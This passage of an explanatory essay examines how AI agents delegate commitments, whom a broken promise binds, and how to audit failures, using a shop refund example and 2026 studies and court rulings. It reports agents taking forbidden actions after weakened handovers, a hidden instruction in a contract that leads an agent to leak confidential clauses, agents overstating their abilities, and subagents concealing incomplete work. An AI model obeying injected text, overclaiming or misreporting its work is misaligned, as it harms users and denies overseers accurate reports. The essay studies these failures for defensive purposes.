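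The second row, which covers promises like the voucher, shows the opposite result. Keeping pending commitments on the list reduced correct results from 10 to 1 in the challenge cases. The logs don't have enough detail to tell whether this safeguard blocked legitimate progress or the agent took unsafe shortcuts in the runs without it.

A follow-up with 40 runs didn't resolve this, because all 40 failed for another reason. The agents first asked the buyer to confirm a new freight charge, although most of the proposals named the logistics company as creditor. The simulation didn't let them correct the request. The case for including pending commitments therefore rests on reasoning from examples like the voucher and has no experimental support yet.

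The other rows don't show a benefit either. In the last row, agents did slightly better without the ledger-derived list and other safeguards, though this could be chance. In a small follow-up that tested only the list, agents got 9 of 10 challenge cases right with or without it. So the 74% result supports one check, with one model, on cases designed to need it.

In most of these tests, agents also completed only about 60% of ordinary changes correctly. In a separate comparison on 477 cases, a dedicated contract system got 53 right, and a set of separate modules with the same capabilities got 54. The two shared much of their code, and in more than 90% of runs the agents never attempted the action the case was meant to test.

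A shop with one refund promise and one voucher promise can avoid much of this difficulty by using an ordinary program. The program lists both commitments and blocks a new refund date until an employee has decided how to treat each one and the customer has confirmed the result. The agent then only has to explain the change to the customer.

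## Passing a commitment's work to another agent

On day 5 of the parcel example, the support agent passed the refund to a payments agent. The handover may have changed who owes the customer the money, but it left the amount and deadline the same, so a program that watches for new terms would have had nothing to check. "Delegation" can mean at least three things here, and the meaning the shop intended determines who is in breach on day 8.

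### Three meanings of delegation

Suppose another company runs the payments agent and stands behind whatever the agent agrees to. The warehouse scanned the parcel on day 4, so before the handover the ledger contains one detached commitment:

C(shop, customer, true, the customer has received 120 euros by the end of day 7)

The payments agent may *replace* the shop as debtor. In that case the shop's entry ends and the ledger gains:

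C(payments agent, customer, true, the customer has received 120 euros by the end of day 7)

Or the shop may stay bound and acquire a commitment of its own from the payments agent. The original entry remains, and the ledger gains one in which the shop is the creditor:

C(payments agent, shop, true, the customer has received 120 euros by the end of day 7)

The shop may instead only *permit* the payments agent to pay up to 120 euros from the shop's account. The original entry remains, and the ledger gains no new commitment.

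| What the handover did | Who owes whom after day 5 | Who is in breach on day 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the debtor | The payments agent owes the customer | The payments agent |
| Added a second commitment | The shop owes the customer, and the payments agent owes the shop | Both, each to its own creditor |
| Gave permission only | The shop owes the customer | The shop |

Replacement is the riskiest of these for the customer, who has to pursue a company she has never dealt with. In Singh's 1999 scheme, the creditor has no say in the change. In contract law, this replacement is called novation and normally requires the creditor's consent, which seems the better rule for a shop's ledger. Twenty years later, Singh's course slides still define delegation as a change of debtor but add that the old debtor "remains ultimately responsible". A program that overwrites the debtor's name would lose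 the record of who holds that responsibility.

Adding a second commitment is the most useful arrangement for an auditor because it helps explain the missing 20 euros. If the support agent asked for 120 euros and the payments agent agreed, both the shop and the payments agent are in breach. If the support agent asked for only 100 euros, the second commitment is for 100 euros. The payments agent discharged it on day 6, so only the shop is in breach.

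The second commitment can also have an earlier deadline. If the payments agent had agreed to pay by the end of day 6, a monitor would have reported the shortfall on the morning of day 7, and the shop could still have sent the last 20 euros in time. The payments agent can also get a commitment from a third agent, creating a chain of commitments, each with its own debtor, creditor and deadline. The customer still deals only with the shop.

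### Why the receiving agent has to accept

Both replacement and a second commitment require the payments agent to accept. Otherwise the shop could create obligations for other companies by sending them messages. Acceptance also matters because the shop may not know whether the payments agent has the money, access and time to do the job.

An agent can also accept work in advance by taking on a role, such as the shop's refund processor. Singh notes that an agent sometimes can't override a role's commitment and has to give up the role to escape it. In his example, a manager may be unable to carry out the role's commitments because the manager's son is on the staff. A payments agent could have a similar problem if one role requires it to pay every valid refund and another forbids payments above 100 euros.

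Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, adds a "delegation contract" to the message that hands over a task. It can contain an objective, free-text success criteria, a budget, a deadline and a limit on further handovers, though nothing yet enforces that limit. An agent whose software doesn't recognise the contract does the task as usual, and the sender checks the deadline and budget when the result comes back. The contract is therefore good evidence of what the sender asked for, but it doesn't show that the receiver agreed to it.

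An agent may accept a job it can't do, and agents seeking work have a reason to exaggerate their abilities. Prakash simulated ten agents, three of which overstated their quality. Giving every task to the agent with the highest self-reported score produced an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random. Self-reported scores did worse than random choice in only 10 of 36 variations of the simulation, mostly those with many exaggerators or large exaggerations. They also did worse in a test with real Claude models (8.9 against 9.3 out of 10), but that test had only ten tasks.

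### Duties handed over in prose

Agents usually hand work over by writing a summary, plan or note for the next agent. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested whether a requirement survives the handover. In one example, a company wants to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but the security review hasn't approved it. A reviewing agent correctly notes that the summary can't go out yet. But the handover describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

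Each of the 1,296 trials had three stages. A reviewer with access to the full policy identified the unmet requirement, and the study includes only trials in which it did so correctly. A second model call wrote the handover in a particular style. A third read the handover and the task, but not the policy, and chose an action. The company's rules never changed during a trial, so any loss came from how the second stage passed on the requirement.

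A requirement *lost its force* if the handover no longer made the action depend on meeting it, even if the text still mentioned it. The table gives results for seven of the styles.

| Style of handover | Requirement lost its force | Next agent chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the requirement directly | 0% | 0% |
| Summarises in a format that keeps the key fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Cites a similar case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
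| Presents the plan before the requirement | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeats that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Leaves the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarises through several simulated steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Repeated summarising damaged the text most, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions. Leaving the approval this way is like a support agent writing "payments will handle the refund", which suggests that someone else is dealing with it.

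These rates don't show how often ordinary handovers go wrong, because the researchers chose styles that they expected to weaken a requirement. They also told the agent at the third stage to rely on the handover and not to treat mere caveats as reasons to stop. So when a handover had turned a requirement into a caveat, some agents that took a forbidden action were following their instructions. Models also differed widely. Across all styles, GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning never chose a forbidden action, while DS-V4-Pro with reasoning did so in 58.3% of trials.

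Sun and colleagues then tried to repair 64 handovers, most of them damaged, and ran each one twice per repair. They described each requirement with four fields: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what the agent may do instead.

| Change | Next agent recognised the requirement | Next agent chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Add all four fields | 99.2% | 0% |
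| Add all except the instruction to stop | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Leave the handover alone and prompt the next agent to check for authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |

The instruction to stop mattered most. In a related test with newly written handovers, adding only that instruction eliminated forbidden actions, while only stating what was missing left their rate at 73.4%. An agent can know that an approval is missing and still not treat this as a reason to wait.

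Prompting the next agent to check worked almost as well as repairing the text, but 95.3% of the handovers were still damaged afterwards. An auditor who looked only at the final action would find nothing wrong, but a later agent or an auditor who reads the same note will get the wrong impression of what the company required.

The field that identifies who can give the approval was also the hardest to measure. Five other models judged 240 handovers without seeing the study's labels. Their majority verdict matched the study's automatic checker in 93% of cases on whether the requirement was still in force, but in only 65% on whether the handover identified the person responsible.

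Under all of these requirements, an agent must *not* act until something happens. Sun and colleagues didn't test commitments to act, and expect these to need different fields. A refund commitment could plausibly erode in a similar way, from "pay 120 euros by the end of day 6" to "the customer is expecting a refund", and the likely result would be a missing payment instead of a forbidden one. Passing the ledger entry itself to the payments agent, along with any summary, would at least preserve the amount and the deadline.

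### A record with duties on both sides

RCM, the coordination mechanism of Nguyen and colleagues, starts from the entry instead of the prose. It keeps the old debtor bound and gives duties to both sides of a handover. Once an agent offers a job to another, the offering agent has to manage the offer, watch the work and step in if something threatens the result. The agent that accepts has to do the work and report anything that affects it. If it passes part of the job to a third agent, it still owes its original result to the agent above it.

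A record has nine possible states. It starts as *requested* and can move through *agreed*, *detached* and *executing* (the receiving agent has reported that it has begun) to one of five endings: *discharged*, *violated*, *cancelled*, *released* or *expired*. Rules reject actions that don't fit the current state, such as starting work on a job that is still *requested*.

The agents change the record by sending each other messages of a few fixed types. The table shows how the shop and its payments agent might use them.

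| Message type | Who sends it | Possible use for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The agent handing over work | The shop asks for 120 euros to reach the customer by the end of day 6 |
| Accept or decline | The receiving agent | The payments agent accepts this version of the terms |
| Query or communicate | Either | The payments agent asks which account to use |
| Notify | Either | The payments agent reports that a transfer failed |
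| Submit and verify | The receiving agent submits, the other verifies | The payments agent sends the bank's record, and the shop compares it with the agreed amount |
| Revise | Either | The payments agent asks for another day, which it gets only if the shop agrees |
| Update or terminate | The agent that handed over the work | The shop marks the job as discharged |

If the payments agent fails, the shop can close that record and give the job to another agent, while its own commitment to the customer continues. Each agent sees only the commitments it is party to. This reduces communication, but an auditor would have to collect the records from every agent in the chain.

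Nguyen and colleagues tested RCM with teams of sixteen agents. On Claw-Eval, a benchmark of office-style tasks in which some tools are deliberately made to fail, they divided the tools among the agents so that none could finish a task alone. RCM outperformed ten other ways of organising a team on both Claw-Eval and Claw-Eval-Live, a benchmark of changing workflows. AgentVerse, which assigns roles to agents, came closest.

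| Benchmark and model | RCM | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval, GPT-5.4 | 72.8 | 66.5 |
| Claw-Eval, Qwen3-4B | 63.0 | 44.3 |
| Claw-Eval-Live, GPT-5.4 | 79.4 | 71.9 |
| Claw-Eval-Live, Qwen3-4B | 61.4 | 59.5 |

With GPT-5.4, RCM's lead mostly disappeared on mathematics and programming problems that need no teamwork. It tied for first in mathematics and scored slightly below the best method in programming (97.0 against 98.5). With the smaller Qwen model, RCM led on both.

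The researchers also created a "Responsibility" score, the average of four measures. Three of them concern explicit failures, such as an error message from a tool.

| Measure, with GPT-5.4 on Claw-Eval | RCM | AgentVerse |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reported the failure | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| An agent changed what it was doing | 99.0 | 95.7 |
| The change solved or avoided the problem | 67.0 | 40.6 |
| Task completion | 65.4 | 58.4 |
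| Responsibility (average) | 82.8 | 72.6 |

Most of the gap comes from the third measure. Agents in both systems nearly always noticed a failure, but those using RCM more often found a way around it. Handling failures this way is valuable, but it is a narrow sense of responsibility, and the system's designers defined it themselves. A payment of 100 euros instead of 120 would probably produce no error message, so the first three measures would not detect it. The score also includes task completion, so it is not surprising that it rises with task performance.

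Nguyen and colleagues removed parts of RCM to find out which ones mattered.

| Version of RCM, with GPT-5.4 on Claw-Eval | Task score | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.8 | 82.8 |
| Give the task first to the most relevant agent only | 61.5 | 73.9 |
| Give the task first to one random agent | 59.1 | 67.5 |
| No explicit duties for the agent handing over work | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| No explicit duties for the receiving agent | 50.4 | 65.0 |
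| No commitment states | 56.6 | 47.8 |
| No links between a job and the work that supports it | 60.8 | 68.9 |
| No fixed message types | 46.7 | 69.3 |

Removing the states lowered the Responsibility score more than any other change did, leaving it below that of every competing system. This is the best evidence that the record itself helps, although removing a part from a system built around it often does more harm than designing the system without it. The results don't show how much AgentVerse would gain from adding the same states.

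The second row of the table weakens the case for RCM. The complete version gives each task to all the agents at the start. When RCM instead started with only the most relevant agent, its task score fell below AgentVerse's 66.5, and its lead on Responsibility shrank from 10.2 points to 1.3. Much of RCM's advantage therefore depends on how many agents receive the task at first, which has little to do with recording who owes what.

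The researchers also used RCM's monitoring method to find the cause of failures in recorded runs from the Who&When benchmark. A monitor had to identify the agent at fault and the decisive error. The scores are F1, from 0 to 100.

| Monitor | Agent | Error | Both together | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCM with GPT-5.4 | 66.3 | 23.9 | 14.7 | 35.0 |
| o3 | 53.1 | 14.9 | 7.4 | 25.1 |
| RCM with Qwen3-4B | 54.9 | 10.9 | 7.1 | 24.3 |
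| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 37.9 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 14.8 |

RCM did best, but there is no result for GPT-5.4 without RCM, so some of the lead over o3, an older model, may come from GPT-5.4 itself. A score of 14.7 for identifying both the agent and the error is far too low to settle a dispute about money. The comparison on ATBench-C, a test of spotting harmful runs, is fairer because it uses the same small Qwen model, which scored 25.5 alone and 73.8 with RCM's method. With the method, it caught 82% of the harmful runs instead of 15%, but a larger share of its warnings were false.

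### Long chains

If each agent in a chain passes its work on, the agent that finally acts may be many steps away from the person who wanted the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, describes how liability could pass back up such a chain. If A hires B and B hires C, A has no agreement with C, so A holds B liable for C's mistake and B seeks compensation from C. For the refund, the customer complains to the shop and the shop complains to the payments company, as the two linked commitments imply.

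B checks C's work and sends A a signed report. A then checks B's own work and whether B checked C's work properly. The signature proves that B made the report and that nobody has altered it since, but B can sign a false report. In the overclaiming study described earlier, agents with subagents often concealed incomplete work, so A needs some evidence that doesn't come from B, such as the bank's record.

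Tomašev and colleagues worry that in a long chain each agent will pass on instructions without thinking about them, and that nobody could reasonably expect the original user to check the tenth subcontractor. Their remedy is a "liability firebreak", a point in the chain at which an agent has to choose between two options:

- It accepts full liability for everything that happens further down, in effect insuring the user against failures by other agents.
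- It stops and asks the human principal to renew its authority.

Suppose the payments agent is about to use a third company's agent to make the transfer. A firebreak at that point requires the payments company either to agree to cover any shortfall or to ask the shop before going ahead. Either way, the shop knows who will compensate it if the transfer goes wrong.

Stopping works well before an irreversible action, and the proposal recommends stricter firebreaks for such actions. It works less well for a duty to act, because the refund is still due on day 7 while the payments agent waits for an answer. The commitment between the shop and the payments agent should therefore specify what happens if nobody replies. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a similar provision for missed checkpoints, in which the agreement names a backup agent that takes over automatically.

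They also warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them. Such a person could be blamed for decisions they never really controlled. They don't specify how many steps a chain may have before it needs a firebreak, and they haven't tested the idea. The proposal also assumes that whoever accepts liability can pay, which an AI agent without a company behind it can't.

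### Dividing a budget along the chain

Agents that pass work on also pass on the right to spend money or computing time. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe an incident in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of 47,000 dollars. Their framework gives each agent a budget and applies a *conservation rule*, which requires that the agents together never use more than the budget they share:

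c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

Here c₁ is what the first agent uses, and B is the total. The rule applies separately to each resource, such as money, web searches or the tokens a model processes. The agent in charge keeps a reserve, typically 10% to 15%, and whatever the other agents don't use returns to a common pool.

Suppose a payments agent has 1,000 euros for the day's refunds. It keeps 100 euros in reserve and gives two helpers 450 euros each. The first helper pays out 330 euros and returns 120, which brings the reserve to 220 euros. The second helper has to pay refunds of 600 euros, so it takes the extra 150 from the reserve, leaving 70. Together the helpers have spent 930 euros, which is within the limit.

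Ye and Tan tested this with three agents that researched, analysed and wrote up fifty topics. They found no violations of the conservation rule, but a program enforced the rule when it divided the budget, so the agents could not break it at that stage. During the work, one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. Software can count tokens only after a call to the model finishes, so a single large call can exceed the limit. Money is easier to control because the amount of a transfer is known in advance, so a gate can refuse one that is too large.

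A budget sets a maximum, so an agent that pays nobody stays within it. The parts of a divided debt, however, must add up to at least the amount owed. If a shop owes a customer 120 euros and splits the payment between two agents, who commit to pay 60 and 40 euros, both can keep their commitments and stay within their budgets, and the customer will still be 20 euros short. The conservation rule doesn't check this sum, but a program can do so when the agents accept.

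### Permission to pay and the duty to pay

Most work on delegation between agents concerns permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how to decide whether an agent may use a tool. It recommends tracing each action back to a person through a graph of who holds authority and who passed it on. Such a graph can show whether the payments agent was allowed to move the shop's money, but not whether it was obliged to.

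*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. It starts with a problem that arises when an agent reads untrusted text. A user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and one agent asks another to format it. A hidden instruction in the contract tells the second agent to send the confidential clauses to an outside address. To limit the damage, DelegateGuard gives every agent a *grant*, and software outside the model checks each proposed action against it. The table shows what a grant might contain for the refund.

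| Field | Possible refund grant |
|---|---|
| Holder | The payments agent |
| Purpose | Refund for return 88 |
| Types of data | The customer's bank details |
| Operations | Read and transmit |
| Permitted destinations | The bank's payment service |
| Further handovers allowed | One |
| Revoked | No |

An agent can pass on a grant only if the new grant is no broader in purpose, data, operations or destinations and allows fewer further handovers. The payments agent could let a helper send the bank details to the bank, but not to any other address. Revoking a grant also revokes every grant that came from it, so a helper can't continue after the shop cancels the payments agent's access.

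In 45 test runs with hidden instructions, a small Qwen model leaked data in 38 without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it. All 45 legitimate tasks still finished. The nine leaks went to a public code-review page, which was a permitted destination. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a check cannot prevent such leaks without examining the message's content. The protection also depends on the first grant being correct. When they added one unnecessary outside address to that grant, 30 of 45 scripted attacks succeeded.

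None of this determines who owes the refund. The grant has no field for a creditor, a result or a deadline, and it doesn't limit the amount. Like any gate, DelegateGuard has nothing to refuse if the payments agent never proposes a payment. On day 8, its log could show that the agent had permission to contact the bank and did nothing wrong, although the customer is still owed 20 euros.

Adding the missing fields to a grant wouldn't be enough, because permissions and duties work differently when agents pass them along a chain. A permission can safely get narrower at each step, since a helper with less access can do less harm. But if a duty shrinks at each step, the last agent may do everything asked of it without the customer getting everything they are owed. Revoking a permission also doesn't cancel the duty. If the shop revokes the payments agent's access on day 6, the agent and all its helpers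 lose permission to pay, but the shop still owes the customer 120 euros.

The two records are most useful together. The 20 euros may have been missing because the shop had capped payments at 100 euros without telling either agent. In that case, the payments agent committed to paying 120 euros when it was allowed to pay only 100. The records in RCM contain an agent's permissions and budget alongside the result it has to produce, so a program could compare them before the agent accepts. On day 5, this check would have found the 20-euro gap, leaving the shop two days to raise the cap or pay the difference itself.

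## Who answers for a broken commitment

Suppose nobody compares the cap with the promise, and the customer is still 20 euros short when day 7 ends. The ledger now lists the refund commitment as violated. The customer wants her money, the shop wants to know what went wrong, and its owner may want an explanation.

### Explaining, causing and paying

Being *accountable* means owing someone an explanation and justification of what happened. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) compares how law, management, politics and other fields use the word, and describes a process with three phases. The accountable party first reports what it did. The other party then questions it, and finally reaches a judgement and may require a remedy.

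Causing a failure is different from having to answer for it. In an example that Cranefield and Oren cite, two people on a bus meet and later marry because a third passenger didn't take the seat between them. The third passenger helped cause the marriage, but nobody would ask for a justification. Managers, by contrast, often have to account for other people's mistakes.

A party is *liable* if the law makes it bear the consequences, for example by paying compensation. In the refund case, the payments agent may have caused the shortfall, a manager at the shop may have to explain it, and the shop may be liable.

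Software can help explain why a commitment was broken. Cranefield and Oren imagine a robot that delivers supplies hours late after an earthquake. The human operator questions the robots and learns that an unmapped obstacle delayed the delivery, and that a rule had stopped the robot from requesting a new map because its old one was only two hours out of date. The operator then changes the rule. Somebody should check such explanations against the log, as with reports of finished work.

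### From the verdict to the remedy

An auditor starts with the debtor in the ledger entry, which is the shop. The customer never agreed to accept the payments company as the debtor instead, so the shop owes her the 20 euros whatever caused the shortfall.

The cause matters more in deciding who bears any extra cost, such as the 10-euro voucher the shop promised if the refund was late. The auditor can look for the cause by tracing the amount back from the bank's record to the payments agent's tool call, then to the message that handed over the job, and then to the shop's settings.

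| What the records show | Cause of the shortfall | Who probably bears the cost of the voucher |
|---|---|---|
| The support agent asked for only 100 euros | The shop's own agent | The shop |
| The payments agent agreed to 120 euros but sent 100 by mistake | The payments agent | The payments company, if its contract with the shop covers such losses |
| The shop had capped payments at 100 euros and told neither agent | The shop's settings | The shop |

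The debtor may also have an excuse. If the customer had mistyped her account number and the bank had returned the payment, the shop would still owe the money but could fairly ask her to overlook the delay. The shop cannot use its cap as an excuse to the customer, because it chose the cap itself.

The cap may excuse the payments company, though. Cranefield and Oren describe a scheme by Baldoni and colleagues in which an agent that takes on a goal can first state what resources it needs, and is accountable for the failure if it asks for too little. Under that scheme, a payments agent that had asked for a spending limit of 120 euros could blame the shop for blocking the payment. Its position would be weaker if it had accepted the job without mentioning a limit.

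The auditor then identifies the person or organisation behind each agent and considers the remedy, which does not change the verdict in the ledger. Cranefield and Oren list four kinds of remedy. Paying the missing 20 euros is *redress*, which gives the customer what the shop owed her. The voucher is *compensation* for the delay. The shop might impose a *sanction* on the payments company, such as a contractual penalty. It can also *guarantee non-repetition* by having a program compare caps with promises before an agent accepts a job.

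### A person or company behind every debtor

A software agent can't be the party ultimately responsible for a broken commitment, because it has no money of its own and nobody can sue it. The guide to the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, 2025) describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". A ledger that names "payments agent" as a debtor therefore also has to identify the company that answers for the agent. Otherwise the shop could prove its case against the agent and have nobody to collect from.

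If the shop runs both agents itself, it is on both sides of any commitment the payments agent makes to it. The commitment can still help the shop find the fault, but it doesn't give the shop anyone to claim against.

The model law is a template that countries can choose to enact. UNCITRAL adopted it in July 2024, and in December the UN General Assembly recommended that all states consider it. Under Article 7, if the parties to a contract have agreed how to attribute an automated system's actions, their agreement applies. Otherwise, each action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide's suggested factors are who deployed the system, who controls how it operates and who benefits from the action. For a promise by the shop's support agent, all three factors point to the shop.

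The shop can't escape this attribution just because it didn't expect the promise. But an optional article gives it some protection. The customer can't rely on an action if two things are true:

- The shop could not reasonably have expected it.
- The customer knew, or should have known, that the shop didn't expect it.

This would probably cover a promise to refund 12,000 euros for a 120-euro coat. It wouldn't cover a promise to refund 120 euros, even if the shop had secretly capped refunds at 100, because the customer had no reason to suspect a mistake.

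Attribution is only a first step towards liability, which the model law leaves to other laws. It also doesn't affect any claim the shop may have against the company that supplies its software. Businesses can settle some of these questions in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

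The law of agency, which determines when one party's acts bind another, may lead to the same result. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this law to chatbots by distinguishing a bot's *actual* authority, which is what its scripts and instructions allow, from its *apparent* authority, which depends on what the business has led customers to believe. A hidden cap limits only actual authority, so a customer who reasonably trusts the shop's official support channel may still be able to hold the shop to the promise. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues for treating AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, since a company can't disown a contract that its human agent signed in its name.

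### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. A page the chatbot linked to gave the opposite rule. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused the discount.

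Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Moffatt also didn't have to check the linked page, because the airline couldn't explain why customers should trust one part of its site more than another.

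The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation rather than enforcing a promise. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on them and lost money. In the vocabulary of commitments, the chatbot had made a false claim about the airline's policy. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 dollars was the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare. The rest was interest and tribunal fees.

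Later decisions vary, partly because they concern different kinds of statement. According to DLA Piper (2026), a German appeal court in Hamm ruled on a case in which a chatbot falsely described two doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine. The court held them responsible as managing directors of the company that ran the chatbot, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party.

*AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that China's Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result about a chatbot's promise. A user asked the chatbot about universities and received the wrong location for a campus. The chatbot insisted that it was right and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court decided that the offer expressed no legal intent and that the developer owed nothing.

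In the United States, the plaintiff in *Smith v. Substack* sued over a support chatbot's assurances. *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2024) summarises the federal court's answer as "Maybe, but not in this particular case".

The refund promise seems closer to the Canadian case than to the Chinese one. A customer can easily believe a shop's support agent speaks for the shop about refunds, but hardly anyone would believe a developer meant to bet 100,000 yuan on the location of a campus. However, these are only a few rulings from different legal systems, and none concerns a chain of agents from different companies.

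### Finding the cause without a record of duties

Courts can decide who is liable without knowing which agent made the mistake, but the shop needs that information to prevent another mistake. Researchers have tested whether language models can find the cause from a log alone.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) set out this task for a benchmark called Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the runs come from two systems of cooperating agents running on GPT-4o. Each run has a label for the decisive error, the earliest mistake that caused the failure. The 2025 paper gave a model the whole log, showed it one step at a time, or repeatedly asked it which half of the log contained the error.

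*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains the two main scores. *Step accuracy* is how often a method picks the exact step, and *agent accuracy* is how often it picks the right agent. Agent accuracy is a looser test because an agent may act many times in one run.

Newer models still often misidentify the exact step. *ReCast* (2026) used the step-by-step method with Qwen3.5-27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on Who&When and a similar benchmark, TraceElephant. The models' first guess was right in 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the set of runs. RCM also often got the step wrong, although it did much better at identifying the agent.

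These scores are hard to compare because they depend on the rules of the test. *DeFA* (2026) reports separately how often a guess is within one or three steps of the right answer. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mostly withholds the correct answer to the original task, because a real investigator often wouldn't have it. *BLADE* (2026) also removes data that would reveal where researchers had inserted an error.

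A commitment record should make the search easier, because the auditor knows the amount was supposed to be 120 euros and can look for the point where it became 100. But nobody has shown how much this helps on Who&When. The benchmark's labels also wouldn't suit every refund, because if the shop had set its cap weeks earlier, the decisive error wouldn't be in the agents' transcript. Even a method that always found the right step wouldn't determine who owes the customer.

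### Recovering the chain

An auditor needs a record of every handover to find where the amount changed. Nian and colleagues propose two measures of whether a log provides this. *Attribution completeness* is the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain of responsibility. *Attribution chain depth* is the average length of the chain the auditor can recover.

Suppose every refund passes through a chain of five: the shop, the support agent, the payments agent, a payment tool and the bank. If the log shows all five for three refunds but only the last two for a fourth, completeness is 75% and the average depth is (5 + 5 + 5 + 2) / 4 = 4.25. If all four chains were missing only the shop, the average depth would still be 4, but completeness would be zero. Average depth can therefore be high even when the log never records who gave the order.

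Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that checks and records tool calls before they run. It adds a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds and signs its records, but it records the agent that made the call more reliably than the chain of agents that led to it. A ledger of linked commitments could fill in that chain, provided the agents record each handover.

If the logs are gone, implicit execution tracing can provide weaker evidence. It hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so an auditor with the right key can estimate which agent wrote which passage. With every agent's name removed, it identified the agent correctly 22% to 24% of the time, while other methods were correct at most about 4% of the time. That accuracy could give an investigator a lead but is too low to settle a dispute.

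A *signed delegation receipt* is stronger evidence of a handover. It records what one party has authorised another to do and carries the first party's cryptographic signature. For the refund, the shop would sign "pay 120 euros for promise 88 by the end of day 6", and the payments company would sign its acceptance. The payments company couldn't later claim that the shop had asked for 100 euros unless it had another receipt with the shop's signature.

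The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has a draft specification for delegation receipts, but it is an individual submission without the organisation's endorsement. Receipts also have a limited role. Nian and colleagues point out that an earlier design for signed delegation tokens covers only the moment of authorisation. A receipt can prove what the shop asked for, but proving what the customer received requires a later record, such as the bank's.

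### When the agent followed the wrong instruction

An auditor may have a complete record of a payment and still be unable to tell who made the mistake. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026) shows this with a payment that needs a further check before a bank can release it. The bank can run a fast check, which takes more staff effort, or ask the customer for clarification, which takes longer. The agent should choose the fast check if the bank's rule prioritizes the customer's convenience, and ask for clarification if the rule prioritizes saving staff effort.

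In both histories, the agent receives the rule that favours the bank and asks for clarification. The bank authorised that rule in one history, but in the other it authorised the opposite rule and somebody reversed it before it reached the agent. Both histories leave the same record of the amount, the time and the decision. The agent did what it was told each time, so to tell the two apart, the auditor needs to see the rule that the bank originally authorised.

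Kurz and colleagues simulated this kind of reversal and found that it changed the chosen route in 4 of 32 distinct situations. Their program always followed the rule it received, but it used fixed decision rules, so the study doesn't show how reliably a language model would do so.

They also tested which facts a program could recover from a damaged record. Each of 47 records contained five facts: the chosen route, the assessment of the payment, the decision to release it, where the case went next, and the money set aside. The table shows how many of the 235 facts the program could recover.

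| Damage to the records | Facts recovered, of 235 | Complete records, of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 235 | 47 |
| The part about the chosen route is missing | 188 | 0 |
| The part about the assessment is missing | 188 | 0 |
| The part about the final commitment is missing or altered | 94 | 0 |
| Everything is missing | 0 | 0 |

These numbers follow from how the researchers stored the facts. The last three facts were all in the part about the final commitment, so losing that part removed three-fifths of the total. The more useful result is that the program always reported a missing fact as unavailable and never reported a gap where there wasn't one, so an auditor can still work with an incomplete ledger.

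However, the test didn't include the most important fact in the example, the rule the bank had originally authorised. For a refund, the equivalent is the instruction the shop approved, which the auditor would have to compare with the message the payments agent received.

### Records in the hands of the debtor

A shop that keeps the ledger could change an entry, leave out a promise or record a false one. Cryptographic hashes help with the first problem, but Kurz and colleagues point out that a hash only shows whether an entry has changed since it was stored. If the shop records a promise of 100 euros when its agent promised 120, the false entry will still pass the hash check.

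The customer is best protected if she also has a copy. The shop could send her a signed version of each entry when the agent makes the promise, so that neither side could change the terms alone. In *Moffatt*, a screenshot of the chat served a similar purpose, and the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

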